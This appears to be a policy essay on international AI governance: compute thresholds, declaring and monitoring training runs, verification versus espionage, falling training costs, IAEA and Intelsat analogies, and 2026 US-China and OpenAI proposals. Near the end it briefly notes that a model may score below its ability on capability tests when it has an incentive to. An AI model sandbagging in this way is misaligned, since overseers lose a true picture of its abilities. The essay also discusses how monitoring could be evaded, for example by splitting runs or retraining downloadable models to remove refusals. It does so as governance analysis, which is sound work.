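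Where capacity is unequal, states can trade concessions on unrelated issues, which Rabitz calls issue linkage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and the ozone fund offered money. Harris similarly concludes that states will accept limits on a technology they don't fear only if the reward is large enough.

### Can governments change the properties?

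If the properties were fixed, governments could do little but wait for a convenient technology. In fact, they can alter some of them.

Substitutes can make a dangerous material less necessary. Since 1978 the United States has helped other countries convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel unsuitable for bombs. More than 100 reactors and related plants have since converted or shut down. Operators of the converted reactors can still do most of their research, and fewer sites hold bomb material that could be stolen. As with CFCs, people accepted a substitute that let them carry on much as before. The Clipper encryption system asked users to accept government access to their keys but offered nothing they especially wanted in return, and few adopted it.

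Better verification can make a difficult technology easier to govern, as managed access did in chemical plants. Biology is the obvious next candidate. At CSIS, an American think tank, specialists from drug and biotechnology companies developed ways to monitor their own plants while protecting trade secrets. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D*, which NTI (2025) published, argues that more openness about research would help to reveal secret weapons programmes and make them more costly to run. Under either proposal, a small laboratory could still be dangerous and look harmless. But the proposals might make inspections worth having, especially if governments don't expect inspections to catch everyone.

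Governments can also make a technology harder to control. In the 1950s the American Atoms for Peace programme shared nuclear materials and knowledge for civilian use. Vermeer notes that the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but also produced much of the system that now restrains them. Countries accepted inspections partly because they got this help in exchange. Nuclear technology therefore looks naturally governable in the table partly because of decisions governments made while it was still new.

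## What do these properties imply for governing AI?

AI would need several rows in the table of eight technologies, because its parts differ almost as much as a uranium plant and an encryption program. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of scarce chips. Companies run those models as a service for more than a billion people. Other models have weights that anyone can download and copy. Armed forces build AI into weapons and planning systems. People who treat these as one technology tend to misunderstand each other, because one is thinking of a data centre and another of a file on a laptop.

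### AI in four parts

The scores in this table are judgements, like those in the earlier one.

| | Training the most capable models | Running them as a service | Downloadable models | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Economies of scale | High | High | High | Medium |
| Barriers to entry | High | High | Low | Medium |
| End users | Few | Many | Many | Few |
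| Physical infrastructure | High | High | Low | Low |
| Closest earlier case | Nuclear technology | Satellite Internet | Encryption software | Cyber weapons |

Training looks like the most governable stage of AI, because it is expensive and few companies lead it. Leading developers seldom publish their costs, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $490 million to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of such runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run in 2026 would cost about $1.2 billion. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Low distinguishability makes training harder to govern. An inspector who watches a training run can't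 tell whether the model will plan air strikes or answer letters, because the same model may do both.

A company that runs a model as a service keeps the weights and receives every request. It can refuse a request, close an account or block a whole country, as SpaceX can with Starlink. It also spreads the cost of training over all its customers, which favours a few large firms. A government can therefore reach a very large number of users through a few companies. However, using intermediaries brings false alarms and surveillance, and governments elsewhere depend on companies they don't control.

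Downloadable models have the same properties that made the encryption controls fail. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply, often cheaply. Running the largest models takes a rack of expensive chips, but users can rent these by the hour. Few companies can make a model worth worrying about, so the decision to publish one is a kind of chokepoint, but control over the model mostly ends once it is published.

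Military systems are few in comparison, and governments own most of them, but they are hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can partly trace what happens inside a model, but not well enough to convince every expert, let alone a rival government. An army could also show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that step with a software update.

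### Declaring a training run

Most serious proposals for governing AI start with training. Daley works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs.

1. The two governments agree which chips to cover and how many operations a training run may use before its developer has to declare it.
2. Each government passes laws that bind its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters, and draws up an inventory of covered chips.
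3. A developer that plans a run above the threshold declares it in advance.
4. During the run, the data centre keeps records of chip use that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It sends narrow reports to a technical secretariat that the two countries govern jointly.
5. The secretariat compares the reports with the chip inventory and other evidence. If something doesn't fit, it asks for managed access, as in the chemical industry.
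6. If it finds a serious breach, by a standard the parties set beforehand, they apply consequences such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

This agreement would give each country early warning of what the other was doing, so neither would have to assume the worst. It wouldn't limit what anyone can build. Daley calls it a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but one that rivals could accept while they keep competing.

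Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of power. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or nearly eight years on 1,000. With cooling and networking, 100,000 H100s draw something like 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the power lines, and the chips come from very few suppliers.

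An imperfect chip inventory would still be useful. If the secretariat couldn't account for 5,000 chips, a secret training run on all of them would take about 19 months, and someone might detect it in that time.

Cheaters could also split a training run among several firms or countries so that no part crosses the threshold. The secretariat would then need rules for adding the parts together and help from every country that hosts many chips. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The monitoring therefore has to work while the chips are running.

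Chips might eventually enforce some rules themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips that would stop after a set number of operations, need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. According to the paper, not all such mechanisms are ready to use. Older chips would lack them, so the inventory would have to cover those chips for years.

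### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

A monitor checking that a run stayed below a threshold may want to know how many chips a country has, how they connect and how busy they are. Daley argues that this information also reveals how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off for weapons inspections. Daley adds that AI makes it worse by improving the analysis of whatever the monitor collects. Even a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to someone who combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side can also store the data and analyse it later with better systems.

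Fear of espionage and demands for inspection reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can collect, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government fear espionage more.

In the earlier algebra, where g, the damage from exposed secrets, was 24, an agreement was possible if openness was between a third and a half. Suppose better analysis makes each unit of openness twice as useful for catching cheats. The minimum falls from a third to a sixth. If the analysis also doubles the damage, the maximum falls from a half to a quarter, and agreement is still possible. If it quadruples the damage, the maximum falls to an eighth and no agreement is possible. So better analysis can help or hurt, depending on whether it improves detection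 more than spying. Daley has no measurements of either effect, and nobody else seems to have any for a whole monitoring system.

Engineers are trying to make it possible to verify compliance without exposing secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a data centre could use one to prove that no training run exceeded the threshold, while keeping the model, the data and the training method secret. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but that is a long way from resisting a hostile intelligence service. A proof also covers only the chips that take part, so it can't rule out an undeclared data centre.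 It also can't prevent spies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Daley also proposes that experts test ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, publish what they safely can, and report their uncertainty. This would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified, as they did in the argument over muffled nuclear tests, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

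### What falling costs do to a threshold

A compute threshold is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs fall much faster. The cost of getting 75 per cent on a science test written for people with doctorates fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

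These figures measure the cost of using a model, but thresholds apply to training, so the effect on a threshold depends on how the two are related. The table below estimates how many operations a capability that needs 10²⁶ today will need in two years.

| Assumption | Fall over two years | Operations needed | Time on 5,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute falls 13-fold a year | 169-fold | 5.9 × 10²³ | 3 days |
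| Training cost falls 13-fold a year, including 1.4-fold from cheaper chips | 86-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| Training compute halves every eight months | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 72 days |

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. All three rows assume that algorithmic improvements continue at a steady rate, help large and small training runs equally, and reach the people trying to evade the rules. The last column also assumes that the hidden chips are no faster than today's.

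The 13-fold rate probably overstates the change in training, because companies also cut prices for commercial reasons and many cheap models were trained partly on the answers of expensive ones, which had to be built first. Limits on the largest runs might therefore also slow the fall in costs. But the data behind the slowest rate are old, and even an 8-fold improvement cuts the secret run from 19 months to less than two and a half.

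A threshold in dollars has the same problem. If a run costs $1.2 billion now and costs fall 13-fold a year, the same capability will cost about $7 million in two years. By the formula for barriers to entry, a group with a hundredth of the money it needs would wait less than two years. If costs fell only as fast as the price of made-to-order DNA did, it would wait more than 14 years.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to monitor more and more training runs. The number grows even under a fixed threshold, because ordinary developers' runs eventually exceed it. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI counted one model trained at that scale in March 2023 and more than 30 by June 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests having experts regularly revise the threshold, using broad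 tests to see when smaller runs match the performance of older, larger ones. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote in parliament. States may be less willing to give an international committee that power, since each revision would change who bears the burden.

Training compute is also a weaker indicator of a model's capabilities than it used to be. Recent models can use more computation to work through each question before they answer. Daley points out that this can produce new capabilities without a new training run. An owner of many chips can also run thousands of copies of a model that was below the threshold. A rule could cover large-scale use as well, but the same data centres serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to examine far more activity.

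Downloadable models further shorten the useful life of a threshold. Suppose they are six months behind the leading models, one of which acquires a dangerous skill in January. If nobody restricts the release of weights, anyone may be able to download a model with the same skill by July. Six months might be enough to repair some software or update DNA screening, but it is hardly enough to negotiate an international agreement. To gain more time, an agreement would have to cover the publication of weights as well as training, and both China and the United States have companies that benefit from publishing them.

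### Inspectors for AI

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body, modelled on the IAEA, for the most advanced AI. The comparison has some merit because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, can be made in only a few plants and are hard to hide in large quantities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which also borrows the bargain behind nuclear inspections. Participating states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and deny chips to countries that stayed out.

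The case against an AI agency modeled on the IAEA is partly technical. AI has far more legitimate users than enriched uranium, and experts disagree more about its danger. Chips also become more useful every year as methods improve, while a kilogram of uranium stays the same. The political objection seems stronger. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states accept much less inspection. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because their companies train the most capable models. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

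### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought suggests that states could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. A small group of allies would sign interim agreements quickly. The United States would have most of the votes but need some support from other members for important decisions, as it did in Intelsat. Other countries could join later with less access to the technology.

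Two differences from satellites favour the idea. The benefits might be so large that even a small share would be worth having. The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but they could also use it to hold out for better terms, which would slow the negotiations.

The other differences are less encouraging. AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, and Intelsat's members kept their military systems separate. Forethought proposes limiting full access to very close allies, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. That would leave out China, which might respond by trying to build AGI faster. Governments also have less to contribute than they had in the 1960s. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns*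 that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. A joint project would have to buy, persuade or compel those companies.

The Intelsat bargain also depended on everyone expecting the United States' lead to shrink, which is why the United States accepted less influence later in return for control at the start. If AI helps its owners to improve AI, the leader may expect its lead to grow and see no reason to make that trade. Forethought doesn't claim that a joint project is desirable, and leaves open how members could enforce their agreement if one of them gained a decisive advantage. A single project would also give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

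### Vermeer's three scenarios

Vermeer argues that the right historical model depends on how AI turns out. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets, governments can borrow from nuclear controls. If it carries little serious risk, they can follow the Internet, where public bodies and companies developed common standards without much compulsion. If it is dangerous but cheap, a better guide is genetic engineering, which is governed through norms among researchers and conditions on funding and materials.

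Each scenario has a drawback. Nuclear-style controls work only while costs are high, and if they stayed in place after costs fell, they could bind only the developers who chose to comply. Internet-style rules would leave states badly prepared if the risks turned out to be serious. Norms among researchers worked at Asilomar because few laboratories could do the experiments, but thousands of people who don't belong to a single research community can modify a downloadable model.

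The scenarios can also coexist. Training the most capable models fits the nuclear scenario today, while older downloadable models already fit the cheap one. Falling costs keep moving capabilities from the first to the second. Governments could reasonably use nuclear-style controls for the newest capabilities while preparing society for when those capabilities become cheap.

### Marking military AI

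Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They put AI in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both are spread through the economy. They therefore propose changing the technology instead of limiting it. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards that make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets.

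This would help inspectors leave civilian AI alone. But a state that wants to hide a weapon has a strong reason to leave off the mark, and armed forces buy much of their AI from civilian companies because it is cheaper and better. Missiles and space rockets became distinguishable in the 1960s because armed forces had their own reasons for building missiles differently. The cartel would have to give armed forces a reason to build military AI differently from civilian AI.

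### What exists in December 2026

Governments have so far created mostly forums for discussing AI rather than rules for it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warned that by the time evidence is clear enough to guide policy, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This warning resembles Collingridge's dilemma. A Council on Foreign Relations article, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that the panel must be political enough for governments to use its work while remaining independent enough that scientists trust it.

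The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue. The forum's main advantage is that everyone can attend. Chesterman cites a UN study that found the G7 countries belonged to all of the prominent AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

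Binding rules on AI mostly leave out defence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to national security work. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions made both easier to adopt, but they leave the fewest rules on the uses of AI with the highest military value. A treaty on autonomous weapons might fill some of the gap, but talks have not produced one.

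The United States and China have taken some steps of their own. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi added the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the same summit, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

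The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work. The two governments give up little by making it, since most generals want to stay in charge of major operations anyway, and it still allows AI to choose targets within an operation that a human has launched. Nobody can verify the promise either. An incident channel may be more useful, because a government that wants to avoid an accidental war has its own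 reasons to use it. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line before they agreed to any limits on missiles.

### Limits proposed by OpenAI

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a reason to control how capable AI becomes relative to people, but insists that companies keep building smarter systems.

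Such limits need a way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

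A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures the result of training rather than the number of operations used, so more efficient training wouldn't make a perplexity limit out of date in the same way. Setting the limit also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which skills will be dangerous.

But perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, and a developer could game it, for example by deliberately making the model predict the test passages badly. A limit might also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting text. Similarly, when the naval treaties capped battleships, countries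 competed in building cruisers instead.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, and a voluntary agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. But the proposal is useful to governments, because they would face the same measurement problem if they negotiated a cap. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to capability. Capability tests come closer to measuring what governments care about, but developers can train models to do well on them, and a model may score below its ability when it has an incentive to.

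### Can it be done, and should it be?

In several respects, history supports the view that states can't control AI. The technology is dual use, mostly private and increasingly cheap, and the two leading countries distrust each other. Almost every attempt to contain software has failed. On this view, an agreement would restrain the countries that comply and help those that don't, so governments would do better to prepare defences, such as safer software and vaccine stockpiles.

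Supporters of compute governance accept much of this for cheap models, but think the most capable ones will need large data centres for at least a few more years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats compute as an imperfect proxy that lets governments act before a dangerous model exists. Supply controls delayed some nuclear programmes, and temporary control of compute could also be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. This argument is strongest for the newest capabilities, and weaker if costs keep falling 13-fold a year or governments waste the time they gain.

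Other people think control is possible but undesirable. A body that could shut down data centres anywhere would have enormous power, and large companies might use its rules to keep out competitors. Delay would also postpone new medicines and economic growth. Chesterman observes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse, so they may see international control as another way for rich countries to keep a technology to themselves. These objections are strongest against a permanent cap and weaker against an agreement to declare training runs, which would stop nobody from building anything.

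Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the 2025 volume. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the technology advances. Kreps's worry about misjudgement is also a good reason to declare training runs, however fast AI develops.

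The prospects for an agreement on AGI depend heavily on how much a state would gain by building it first. If AGI would let one state dominate all the others permanently, the others would have no later chance to punish a state that cheated successfully, and the leader would have no reason to reveal its plans. Fearon thinks that AGI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect them from networks. If that is right, a state could survive coming second, and agreements have a better chance. But Karl Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe, so a state might attack a rival's data centres out of fear of an advantage that the rival could never have obtained.

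Governments can test whether monitoring works before they settle these arguments. Scientists began testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban long before diplomats finished the treaty. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national trials or unofficial exercises among laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists. The United States and China could compare results through the dialogue they set up in September without giving up any chips.
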